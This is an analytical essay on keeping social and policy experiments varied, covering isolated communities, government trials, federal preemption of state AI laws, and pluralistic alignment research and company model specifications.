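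Advanced AI could remove most of these difficulties. It could write exciting novels that fit the community's beliefs, teach mathematics well without mentioning evolution, and read every message the children received. If people no longer needed jobs, they would lose much less by isolating themselves. If the elders also stopped ageing, they could still be running the community in the year 3000.

The parents might reasonably do this to protect their child if companies and political movements used AI to manipulate people. But a filter that blocks manipulation can also block honest criticism, and parents who fear both may not try to tell them apart.

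Better evidence might not change the community's mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and they think people may use AI in the same way. If one AI system told a believer that her faith was mistaken, she could switch to another that didn't.

The scenario is speculative. Teenagers could use AI to get around the filters, AI companies could refuse to hide basic science from children, and governments could require parents to teach it. Strict communities lose members today, and some probably still would, but a community would no longer have to open up to survive.

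A world of such communities would have plenty of variation but almost no judging or copying. Working apart helped the pairs of students in Derex and Boyd's experiment only because they later visited one another.

MacAskill notes that even if borders were permanent and nobody could ever conquer anyone else's territory, ideas could still spread and change how people lived. Discovery would end only if each territory also kept out ideas from elsewhere and stopped trying new ones of its own. A thousand such societies could then keep making their own mistakes indefinitely, much as a single world regime would.

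## Rules that keep public experiments varied and informative

Communities that isolate themselves stay distinct but learn little from their differences. Governments can write rules that encourage experiments and help people learn from the results. Each of the main proposals addresses one problem and has its own drawbacks, so a country would probably need to combine several.

### Paying for trials and choosing where to run them

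A central government can design experiments itself. Wiseman and Owen describe how the US Department of Agriculture did so after dust storms stripped topsoil from farmland. The department sent agents to remote areas to build research stations, where they tested ways of conserving soil and demonstrated them to farmers. The Civilian Conservation Corps, a federal work programme, then applied the methods around the country, varying them by region. Federal, state and local bodies now share the work, and scientists have published hundreds of papers on the results.

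Wiseman and Owen argue that federal experiments like this one can be far more rigorous than a patchwork of state laws. The federal government has more money and expertise, and it owns land where it can run trials. Soil is a fairly easy subject, though, because researchers can measure erosion and nearly every farmer wants less of it. People agree much less about what a good school or a fair welfare system should achieve.

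The central government can also pay districts to experiment, which reduces free-riding. In the earlier example of two identical districts, a grant slightly above 0.05, about a sixth of a trial's cost, would persuade both to experiment. The grant should not depend on success, because fear of failure is one reason politicians avoid trials.

How much policies vary depends heavily on what the government rewards. One of Wiseman and Owen's other cases is Race to the Top, a $4.35 billion competition for school funding that the US Department of Education launched in 2009. Many states changed their education laws to improve their chances. But the department gave points for particular reforms, including the adoption of common academic standards, so the competition also made states more alike. A fund for untried policies would have to favour plans that differ from those already being tried, which would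 give applicants a reason to exaggerate how new their plans were.

Governments also need to run trials in places that resemble the rest of the country, which Chinese ministries often failed to do. Choosing sites by lottery removes favouritism, but a small lottery can still pick an unrepresentative group. In the made-up country described earlier, a policy helps the 30 rich districts but does slight harm overall. If the ministry draws ten districts at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four rich ones, which would make the policy look beneficial. It can avoid this by drawing three districts from the rich group and seven from the poor group.

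Districts picked by lottery may not want the policy or may lack the staff to run it. A government can ask for volunteers and choose among them at random, but the result will then apply only to places willing to volunteer.

In the late 1990s, Mexico used a lottery to test Progresa, a programme that paid poor families whose children attended school and health check-ups. The government could not afford to enrol everyone at once, so some villages would have had to wait even without a trial. It randomly chose 320 of the 506 villages in the evaluation to start in 1998. Families in the other 186 went without payments for well over a year, until about the end of 1999. More children stayed in school in the villages that started early, especially girls of secondary-school age. The next president, from a rival party, kept the programme and expanded it, and many other countries copied the design. But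 a later Mexican government abolished the programme in 2019.

### Judging results and publishing failures

Connecticut's governor could claim that his speeding crackdown had worked because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as success. A government can prevent this by announcing before a trial what it will measure and when, and what result would make it stop.

A government should also publish the trials that fail. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, examined all 126 trials that two American units had run to test small changes in how governments communicate. The changes raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In similar trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication. An official who read only the journals would have expected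 about six times the benefit that these units achieved.

A fixed evaluation plan can miss unexpected effects. If Arkansas had planned only to count new jobs under its Medicaid work requirement, the evaluation would have missed the people who lost their insurance. Evaluators should be free to report surprises, as long as they say which measures they chose in advance. The duty to publish works better if an independent body enforces it, because officials dislike publishing results that their opponents can use against them.

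### Waiting before adopting one policy, and setting an expiry date

Callander and Harstad describe late harmonization, in which a central government imposes one policy after local trials. This can encourage those trials under narrow conditions, but it ends comparisons between districts once the policy applies everywhere. A government can keep some comparisons by exempting a few districts for several years, or by letting any district opt out if it tests an alternative. People in those districts may wait longer for a policy that works, and companies have to follow more than one set of rules.

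Since 2017, the Affordable Care Act has let American states replace parts of the federal scheme if their own plans cover about as many people, at least as well and as affordably, without adding to the federal deficit. Most states that have used this option have chosen the same policy, reinsurance, which helps insurers pay for their most expensive patients. The states may have been right to copy a good idea, but letting them differ has not produced much variety.

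Expiry dates make it easier to reverse a decision. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should all require renewal after a set period, such as 20 years. If AI greatly speeds up events, they could instead expire after a set amount of computation. He thinks temporary rules are especially suitable when nobody yet knows enough to decide well, for instance about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of resources in space.

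Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that people would not know what their property was worth as each deadline approached.

A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, and after five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. MacAskill says the interim terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. The United States lost its initial voting majority in the later negotiations.

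Other expiry dates have had mixed results. Congress let a ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004 after ten years. It repeatedly renewed some of the surveillance powers granted after the September 11 attacks, which did not lapse until 2020. Renewal can therefore become a formality, or a deadlocked legislature can let a useful law lapse by accident. Legislators would have more evidence if the law also required an independent evaluation before the renewal vote. The expiry date also has to come early, before a regime has gained enough power to ignore it.

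### Nozick's framework for utopia

All of these rules assume that a government decides who takes part in an experiment, whereas Nozick wanted individuals to decide for themselves. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to imagine that anyone could create a world and fill it with other people, each of whom could leave for a world of their own design. Only worlds that no member wanted to leave would last. Nobody could exploit the other members, because they would leave.

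Nozick thought a real society could approximate this with many communities and a right to move between them. He doubted that anyone could design the best society in advance, partly because people differ so much. Communities would try different designs, and people would leave the ones they disliked. A community could ban books or require its members to share their property, as long as they had joined voluntarily and could leave. A central authority would settle disputes between communities and protect the right to leave.

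The framework works less well when leaving is expensive. Suppose a family would have to spend $30,000 to move and expects to stay in the new place for ten years. Ignoring interest, the move is worth the money only if staying would leave the family more than $3,000 a year worse off. A family that can't raise $30,000 has to stay even if it is losing much more than that. Rich people's preferences therefore have more influence than poor people's on which communities survive.

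Communal property makes leaving harder still. Hutterites own their farms in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony in Manitoba after joining another church had no right to any share of the colony's assets, even though they had worked there for years. A rule that guaranteed departing members a share would protect their freedom to leave, but if enough people left, the payouts could bankrupt a colony whose remaining members wanted to continue.

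Children do not choose their community. Nozick acknowledged this and wrote that society must somehow ensure that children learn about the alternatives. Courts have found this difficult. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have considered the children's wishes.

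A government could reduce these problems by paying for poor people's moves and requiring every community to teach children about life elsewhere. But paying for moves requires redistributive taxes, which Nozick thought unjust, and the teaching requirement gives the central authority power over how communities raise their children. Free exit therefore seems to need a stronger government than Nozick was willing to accept. Even then, departures would be an imperfect measure of a community's success, because they would show that people disliked it but not which of its rules had caused the trouble.

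### Ostrom's overlapping centres

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which several authorities overlap, so people can turn to a different one without moving. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how this worked for the groundwater beneath Los Angeles County.

By the 1940s, cities, water companies and industrial firms had pumped so much groundwater from West Basin that seawater was seeping in. Each user benefited from pumping more, while all shared the damage. Some users went to court in 1945, and the parties negotiated limits on how much each could pump. The court issued its final judgment in 1961. Voters also created one local district to import water and another to refill the underground supply. A county agency pumped fresh water into wells along the coast to keep seawater out, and a state agency monitored how much each user took.

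Nearby areas solved similar problems differently. Users of Raymond Basin, around Pasadena, had reached a settlement earlier, and West Basin's users borrowed from it. Orange County relied on a pumping tax instead of fixed limits. People in each area could therefore see how a different arrangement worked without adopting it.

The West Basin dispute took 16 years to resolve, while seawater continued to damage the supply. Users could accept limits more easily because they could buy imported water. The case is good evidence that overlapping authorities can manage a shared resource, but it can't show that a single regional agency would have done worse. Overlapping authorities also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame.

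### Special zones and charter cities

A special economic zone gives one area different rules from the rest of the country, usually lower taxes and simpler regulation. A charter city goes further and may have its own courts and civil law. Both let a government test linked policies together without changing the whole country.

Shenzhen, which became a special economic zone in 1980, grew from a group of towns and villages into one of China's largest cities. Its location next to Hong Kong and the backing of national leaders were unusual advantages. *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) uses satellite images of lights at night to estimate growth in 346 zones in 22 countries, and finds that zones had difficulty sustaining their growth. Most zones change only business rules, so these results are weak evidence about more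 ambitious political experiments.

Honduras tried something closer to a charter city with a 2013 law that allowed largely self-governing zones, including Próspera on the island of Roatán. The Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, and Próspera's developers filed an international claim for nearly $11 billion in response, arguing that the country had promised them decades of legal stability. Investors need some assurance before they build a city, but a promise that lasts for decades can make a failed or unpopular experiment very expensive to end. A government could limit this risk by agreeing on compensation for early closure before anyone invests.

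### What should not vary

Some experiments harm people outside the group that chose them, as when smoke from a town with lax pollution rules drifts into the next town. The town with lax rules will judge its policy a success because it gets most of the benefits and little of the harm. A higher authority should either limit the smoke or make that town pay for the damage.

Basic rights should not vary either. A society does not need to test torture or slavery in one province to learn whether they are acceptable, and the victims could not consent to such a trial. But people disagree about how long the list of basic rights should be. A longer list leaves less room for experiments and could impose one culture's preferences on everyone.

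The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more extreme danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful inventions) or grey (inventions with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, somebody would probably use one. Humanity has been lucky that nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to produce.

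Variety normally protects a society, because other groups learn from one group's mistake without being harmed by it. But variety adds to the danger when a single mistake can destroy everyone. If 200 independent groups each have a 1% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 87%.

Bostrom argues that if such technologies exist, civilization could protect itself only with much more effective policing and global governance. In one illustration, everybody wears a device that continuously sends video and sound to monitoring stations, where AI helps identify suspicious behaviour. He does not recommend building this system now and acknowledges that it could help a tyrant.

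That danger is the main objection to his argument. An authority able to stop any group from developing a dangerous technology could also stop groups from trying a new religion or form of government. It might never give up its power, because AI could remove many of the things that ended earlier regimes. A global monitoring system would therefore be an experiment on everyone, possibly an irreversible one. If people misjudged the original danger, they could give up their freedom to correct other mistakes for protection they did not need.

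The reply is weaker against narrow controls. International inspectors already track nuclear material in many countries without deciding how those countries run their schools or choose their leaders. Governments could similarly monitor the scarce inputs to a dangerous technology, if it has any. Narrow controls would not work in Bostrom's hardest case, a weapon that anyone can make from ordinary materials.

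The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the commerce secretary a fairly narrow power over AI. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could suspend the development or use of an advanced AI model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one of several causes, such as a cyberattack by the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge it in court.

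### Should federal law override state AI laws?

The same bill is part of a dispute over which AI laws American states may write. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. At the end of November 2026, Congress had still not passed a law to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

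States have continued to legislate on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that legislators had introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025.

The House has considered three versions of a federal override, all involving Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

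| Version | State laws it would override | How long the override would last |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports | No end date in the official summary |
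| Trahan's outline of November 2026 | Laws in these areas that protect people less than the federal one | Full text not yet public |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in committee. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were working on a separate draft that would also override state laws. Talks on that draft had stalled by late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes Trahan's version more likely to advance there, though it would still need to pass the Senate.

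#### The case for one federal law

Supporters of an override argue that companies, especially start-ups, will struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that some state laws improperly regulate business beyond the state's borders. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that an override would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much adoption would speed up.

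The cost to start-ups is a weak argument for overriding the laws that the FRONTIER Act targets, because those laws apply to developers of the largest models. The argument is more relevant to the many state laws on how businesses use AI, but the bill would leave most of those in place.

A stronger argument for federal law is that states cannot do everything the federal government can. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Illinois requires AI companies to hire independent auditors but gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for those auditors. Since the companies pay the auditors, they may choose the least demanding ones. A federal agency, with far more expertise than any state agency, could license auditors and set minimum standards. Without a federal law, federal officials may improvise, as they did in June 2026, when their use of export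 controls effectively made Anthropic withdraw public access to one of its models.

These are good reasons for a federal law, but Congress could pass one without overriding the states.

#### The case for leaving room to the states

Congress has already learned from state experiments with AI laws. California required developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans, New York passed a similar law, and Illinois added audits. The June federal draft copied parts of California's law almost word for word. Bullock also notes a weakness that appeared within months of the California law taking effect. A company could comply by publishing a vague document, as he says Elon Musk's xAI did. The federal draft would address this by letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents.

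Colorado replaced its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems before the law could produce any evidence of how well it worked. The law drew lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a milder one, before any court had ruled and before the original had taken effect.

Opponents also argue that people in different states should be able to choose different protections, such as those for children who use chatbots. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act would address part of this criticism by preserving laws that protect minors and most rules on how people use AI.

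#### Whether Congress should wait

It is still early for Congress to choose the best state policy from the results of trials. California's law took effect only in January 2026, and Illinois's audit requirement had not yet begun when Bullock wrote. Congress can compare the wording of these laws, but it knows little about their effects.

Waiting for results from state trials would help less with catastrophic risks than with most policies. Catastrophes are rare, so several quiet years would not prove that a state's rules worked, and a disaster caused by a badly regulated model could harm the whole country. State trials also aren't fully separate, because a company usually trains one model for customers everywhere. If California's rules make that model safer, people in Texas benefit too, so researchers can't use Texas to see what would have happened without the rules. These are good reasons for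 an early federal minimum standard for how developers build and test the largest models.

The argument does not apply to most rules about using AI. A state can require employers to tell applicants when software screens them, and researchers can compare its job market with that of a neighbouring state. Congress would lose this useful evidence if it imposed a single national rule now.

Even for catastrophic risks, the breadth and duration of a federal override of state laws matter. Bullock thinks the June draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because its broad override would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He expects AI to become more dangerous in those years, and because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, he fears the country could be left with rules designed for 2026. The draft's three-year limit would at least return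 the decision to the states automatically. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but according to the official summary, its override does not expire as its emergency orders do.

Trahan's federal floor would let states keep trying stricter rules but stop them from trying weaker ones. That limit on experiments seems reasonable when the danger crosses state lines. The floor is harder to apply to state rules that differ in kind from the federal ones. If a state wanted to replace published safety plans with unannounced inspections, somebody would have to decide whether this protected people more or less than the federal law, and a cautious court might reject it simply because it was different. Congress could let a federal agency approve such alternatives for a few years, on condition that the state published the results.

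## Designing AI systems that leave room for differences

Towns that are legally free to experiment may still all try the same thing if they rely on an AI system that gives everyone the same answer. Developers can reduce this risk through pluralistic alignment, which means training or configuring AI systems to serve people with differing values rather than a single averaged set of values.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

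In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

| Form | What the system does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions the public considers reasonable | Presents the range of views that people hold | Describes the cases for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, and no change |
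| Steerable pluralism | Answers faithfully from a stated set of values | Explains what follows if access for people with limited mobility comes first |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as people in a population do | Gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, if residents are split that way |

The three forms would affect social experiments differently. The first gives every council the full list of options, but it is the same list for all of them. The second lets a council work out what its own residents' values imply. The third would give different councils different answers without anyone asking for variety, but it favours popular ideas. If twenty councils each received one answer, a proposal that 1% of people support would have only an 18% chance of reaching any of them. Mill expected improvements to come from a few unusual people, so this is a drawback.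 All three forms also start from opinions that people already hold, so they may not produce an arrangement that nobody has thought of.

### How well current models do

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans for their views on 60 contested questions and had them rate answers from eight models. The researchers grouped participants by which of one another's statements the participants agreed with. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it felt, on average, that the model's answer mostly represented them. On average, the models covered 39% of viewpoints.

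On gun control, for example, participants held six views. An answer that covered only the most popular view (61% of participants) and a compromise (5%) would score 2 out of 6, even though it represented about two-thirds of participants. When the researchers weighted views by popularity, the average score rose to 48%. A model that covered only the most popular view on every question would have scored 52%.

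The test is strict and may be unfair to balanced answers. An answer that gave each of six views a fair paragraph could score zero, because all six groups might feel only partly represented. The results are also limited to models from 2025. But the test does show that a neutral answer can leave people out. Among seven of the models, those rated more neutral by people in another study tended to cover fewer viewpoints. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, though a centrist answer could plausibly seem neutral while leaving out people with other views.

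Models differ much more in how far users can steer them. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by telling them to support or reject 32 values at different strengths. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their answers a lot. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 changed little, especially when told to reject values such as benevolence. When the researchers specified five values at once, the strongest one dominated the answer, so a community with a complicated outlook might get a simplified version of it. In *POW* (2025), most of the models tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for ones that were economically right-wing and socially liberal.

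Training can make a model more faithful to a particular group. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on the most common survey answers of 13 American groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the best method raised the share of answers matching the intended group from 29% to 41%. Telling a model which group to represent, without training, raised it to 30%. Every group gained, but the models already represented Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap. The method also teaches a model only a group's most common view, so it leaves out people such as Republicans who disagree with most other Republicans.

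The evidence on distributional pluralism depends on how researchers question the models. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 survey questions about economics and asked models either to estimate how Americans had answered or to play individual respondents. The table shows the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey.

| Method | Average error |
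|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 estimates the shares | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B estimates the shares | 21% |
| Qwen3-14B before tuning plays respondents | 26% |
| Assume that every answer is equally common | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B plays respondents | 46% |

The tuned Qwen model estimated the spread of opinions fairly well, but when it answered as the people who held them, its answers matched that spread less closely than an even split would have. Tuned models also made groups seem about twice as different from one another as they were. A developer might avoid this by having the model first estimate the share of people who hold each opinion, then drawing answers in those proportions.

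### Training for variety

Developers can also train a model directly to match the spread of opinion. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) did this with a very small model and about a thousand survey questions. On questions it had not seen, the trained model's average distance from the real answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole survey. But when Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost much of its creative ability. Larger models may lose less, but developers would need to check for such side effects.

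Two other methods look promising. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models on tasks with many acceptable answers. In 9 of 15 comparisons, the probabilities these models gave were more accurate than those from both untuned and conventionally tuned models. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has a model write out the perspectives of different groups, then combines the predictions based on them, with no extra training on survey results. Its errors were 8% to 26% smaller than those of an earlier method that used a separately trained model for each community.

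Ordinary tuning may also destroy less variety than the similarity of a model's repeated answers suggests. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers the explanation that tuned models give longer answers, each combining points that an untuned model would make in separate answers. A council that weighs all the options in an answer may therefore lose little variety, but one that adopts the first suggestion still loses it.

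### Deciding which differences matter

An adviser could describe the same pension reform in fifty ways without giving a government any more options. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) found a related problem in reward models, which score answers during tuning. When a user's profile included both values and a preferred writing style, the models tended to favor answers that matched the style over those that matched the values. A system trained on such scores might recommend the same policy to a religious town and a secular one, changing only the tone.

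*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that measuring diversity requires first deciding which differences count, and that the people affected should make that choice.

1. People choose the features they care about and score each answer from 0 to 1 on each feature.
2. The average scores over many answers are the model's default.
3. The distance between an answer's scores and the default is its deviance.

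A model becomes more homogeneous when a few features come to dominate its answers, or when its answers cluster more tightly around the default. For the first kind of change, Rios-Sialer borrows a measure from ecology, the effective number of options:

exp(−Σ p log p)

where p is each option's share of the answers. If an adviser's answers about car-free streets are split 50%, 30% and 20%, it is in effect offering 2.8 options. If they are split 90%, 5% and 5%, it is offering only 1.5. For pensions, a government could count differences in who pays and who qualifies, and ignore differences in wording.

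Rios-Sialer tried the method on love stories that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about a nurse. The nurse was almost never a man, and 99% of the couples were of different sexes. When Rios-Sialer supplied an opening about "the nurse and his partner", most of the nurses were men, but in some stories the nurse still became a woman.

To reduce homogenization, Rios-Sialer suggests drawing answers from a pool of differently tuned models, or making unusual answers more likely by setting

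new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × deviance)

where β controls the strength of the change. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer recommends a lottery-chosen council, and 10% of answers do. The default is then 0.1, so those answers have a deviance of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1. Setting β to 2 raises the share that recommends a lottery to about 35%.

Rios-Sialer has not tested these proposals. An answer may be rare because it is bad, so the framework lets people specify features to avoid. It also allows for useful homogenization, such as making answers consistently non-abusive. Choosing the features is harder. An official who omits a feature that matters to a minority will not notice when it disappears, though some minorities prefer not to be visible to officials at all.

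### More developers and more rule-writers

If each developer makes different mistakes, a society could preserve variety by using many models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results give this some support. The best single model covered about 41% of viewpoints, while all eight models together covered 69%. Part of that gain may be due to chance, because eight answers are more likely than one to satisfy a group, even if they all come from the same model. The eight models still left out nearly a third of viewpoints, as one might expect when companies train on much the same text.

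Open weights let a town or religious community tune its own copy of a model. Tuning helps most with values, which the community can teach with its own examples, and less with ideas, because the copy keeps most of what the original learned. In 2025, Swiss public institutions trained an open model, Apertus, from scratch on text in more than a thousand languages. Projects like this give a country more independence, but they may add little variety if they use the same web pages and tuning methods as other developers.

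The public can also help write a model's rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Based on their votes, participants fell into two groups with different opinions, and the organizers kept rules that had support in both. A model trained on these rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

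This process gave ordinary people a say, but it left out the proposals that divided them. It therefore produced a single set of rules that more people could accept. A society that wants to learn from its differences might prefer several sets. Different groups could each write rules for their own models and compare the results.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution it published in January 2026. In it, the company says it wants Claude to act in ways that people of many traditions could reasonably accept, to help people on their own terms, and to be wary of making the world more uniform. Anthropic argues that helping people with their own projects can make society better able to experiment and can keep power more evenly distributed.

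The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Such refusals are a response to the danger that loyal AI soldiers and police could make a regime permanent.

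OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organized around five values, which include human agency but not pluralism. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits.

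OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the revision, opposed leaving control of AI "in the hands of a few", though OpenAI is itself one of the few leading developers. OpenAI wrote that it wants models to follow this chain of command because it values autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that it was wary of training them to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own views. That is a good argument for diversity, since a model's independent judgment would be the same everywhere. Anthropic accepts more of the risk of this uniformity in exchange for a model that might refuse to help a tyrant.

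These documents describe what the companies want, and their models may behave differently. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the new Spec similar to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. Anthropic's document is hard to judge from the tests of coverage and steering because those tests used Claude models released before the document. A fair test would train models with and without these passages and compare how many distinct policies they suggest to different towns.

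### Living with permanent disagreement

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and five co-authors think much of alignment research rests on a doubtful assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one set of ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), they compare society to a quilt that people keep adding to and repairing, and that holds together even though its patches never match. They therefore argue that AI developers should help people manage conflict rather than look for values that everyone will eventually share.

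They propose four principles.

- Contextual grounding: a system should fit the situation it is in. A joke that suits a comedy writer may not suit a funeral director.
- Community customization: different communities should be able to set different rules for their systems.
- Continual adaptation: the rules should change as people's norms do.
- Polycentric governance: several overlapping authorities should oversee AI, with no single one in charge of everything.

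Leibo and his co-authors worry that a single set of values for everyone would provoke resistance and weaken trust in institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people will converge, but they focus mainly on trade between groups, while Leibo's group emphasizes norms and institutions.

The case for customization holds whether or not people would eventually agree. Customization may only delay agreement among people who would eventually reach it, but imposing one view on people who never would means suppressing the others indefinitely. Still, a delay does serious harm to people who live under a cruel practice in the meantime, so customization needs limits that apply to everyone. Groups with different values also need to share something, such as an accepted way to settle disputes, and some may reject even that.

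Keeping the peace isn't enough for discovery, either. Continual adaptation would also have to include changes in response to other communities' results.

### Personal assistants and shared experiments

A social experiment needs a group of people who do the same thing for long enough to see what happens. Giving everyone a personal assistant could make this harder, even though it might seem the most pluralistic design. Suppose twelve families agree to pool their income and childcare for five years. If each parent has an assistant devoted to that parent's preferences, it may point out every week in which the arrangement is a bad deal for that parent. Even if the advice is good, the families could then abandon an experiment that would have benefited them all by the third year.

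Personal assistants may also show people fewer alternatives. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the opinions in about 1,200 Reddit discussions. The models covered fewer of these opinions once a user had revealed a belief. Reddit users aren't typical of the public, but the finding matters for assistants that remember past conversations, which will usually have information about their users' beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues describe a possible "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even after changing conditions have left both out of date.

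The families could respond by agreeing on instructions for a shared assistant, while keeping their private assistants for outside advice. AI could also help them negotiate or find a thirteenth family that wanted to join. So personalization need not weaken communities, and the evidence so far is about answers to individuals. But a company that sells assistants to individuals has little reason to design them for groups.

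### Who does the steering

A system that adapts to any group's values will also adapt to those of an oppressive group. Kim and colleagues warn that people could use steering to amplify harmful ideologies. The models that were hardest to turn against benevolence did worst on steerability, but many people would consider that resistance a virtue.

If the elders of a strict community build an AI application for its members, the elders are the developer and the members are the users, so under the chain of command the elders' instructions normally take priority. The system could then enforce conformity within the community, even though it would allow differences between communities.

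Developers can answer part of this objection by setting limits that no customer can override. Anthropic, for instance, lets businesses restrict what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests. It also wants Claude to tell users when it can't help, so that they can look elsewhere. Such rules protect dissenting members of a community in somewhat the same way as a right to leave. But they also let a few companies decide how far every community may differ, which is a good reason to keep the list of limits short and public.

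Company rules don't bind a group that runs an open-weight model, because the group can remove the model's limits. A government could restrict open weights, but that would also take independence away from harmless communities, and a determined regime could still train its own model. It may be more practical to make sure a group's members can also use an assistant their leaders don't control. That would help an adult with a phone and some privacy, but not a young child whose parents choose every device in the house.
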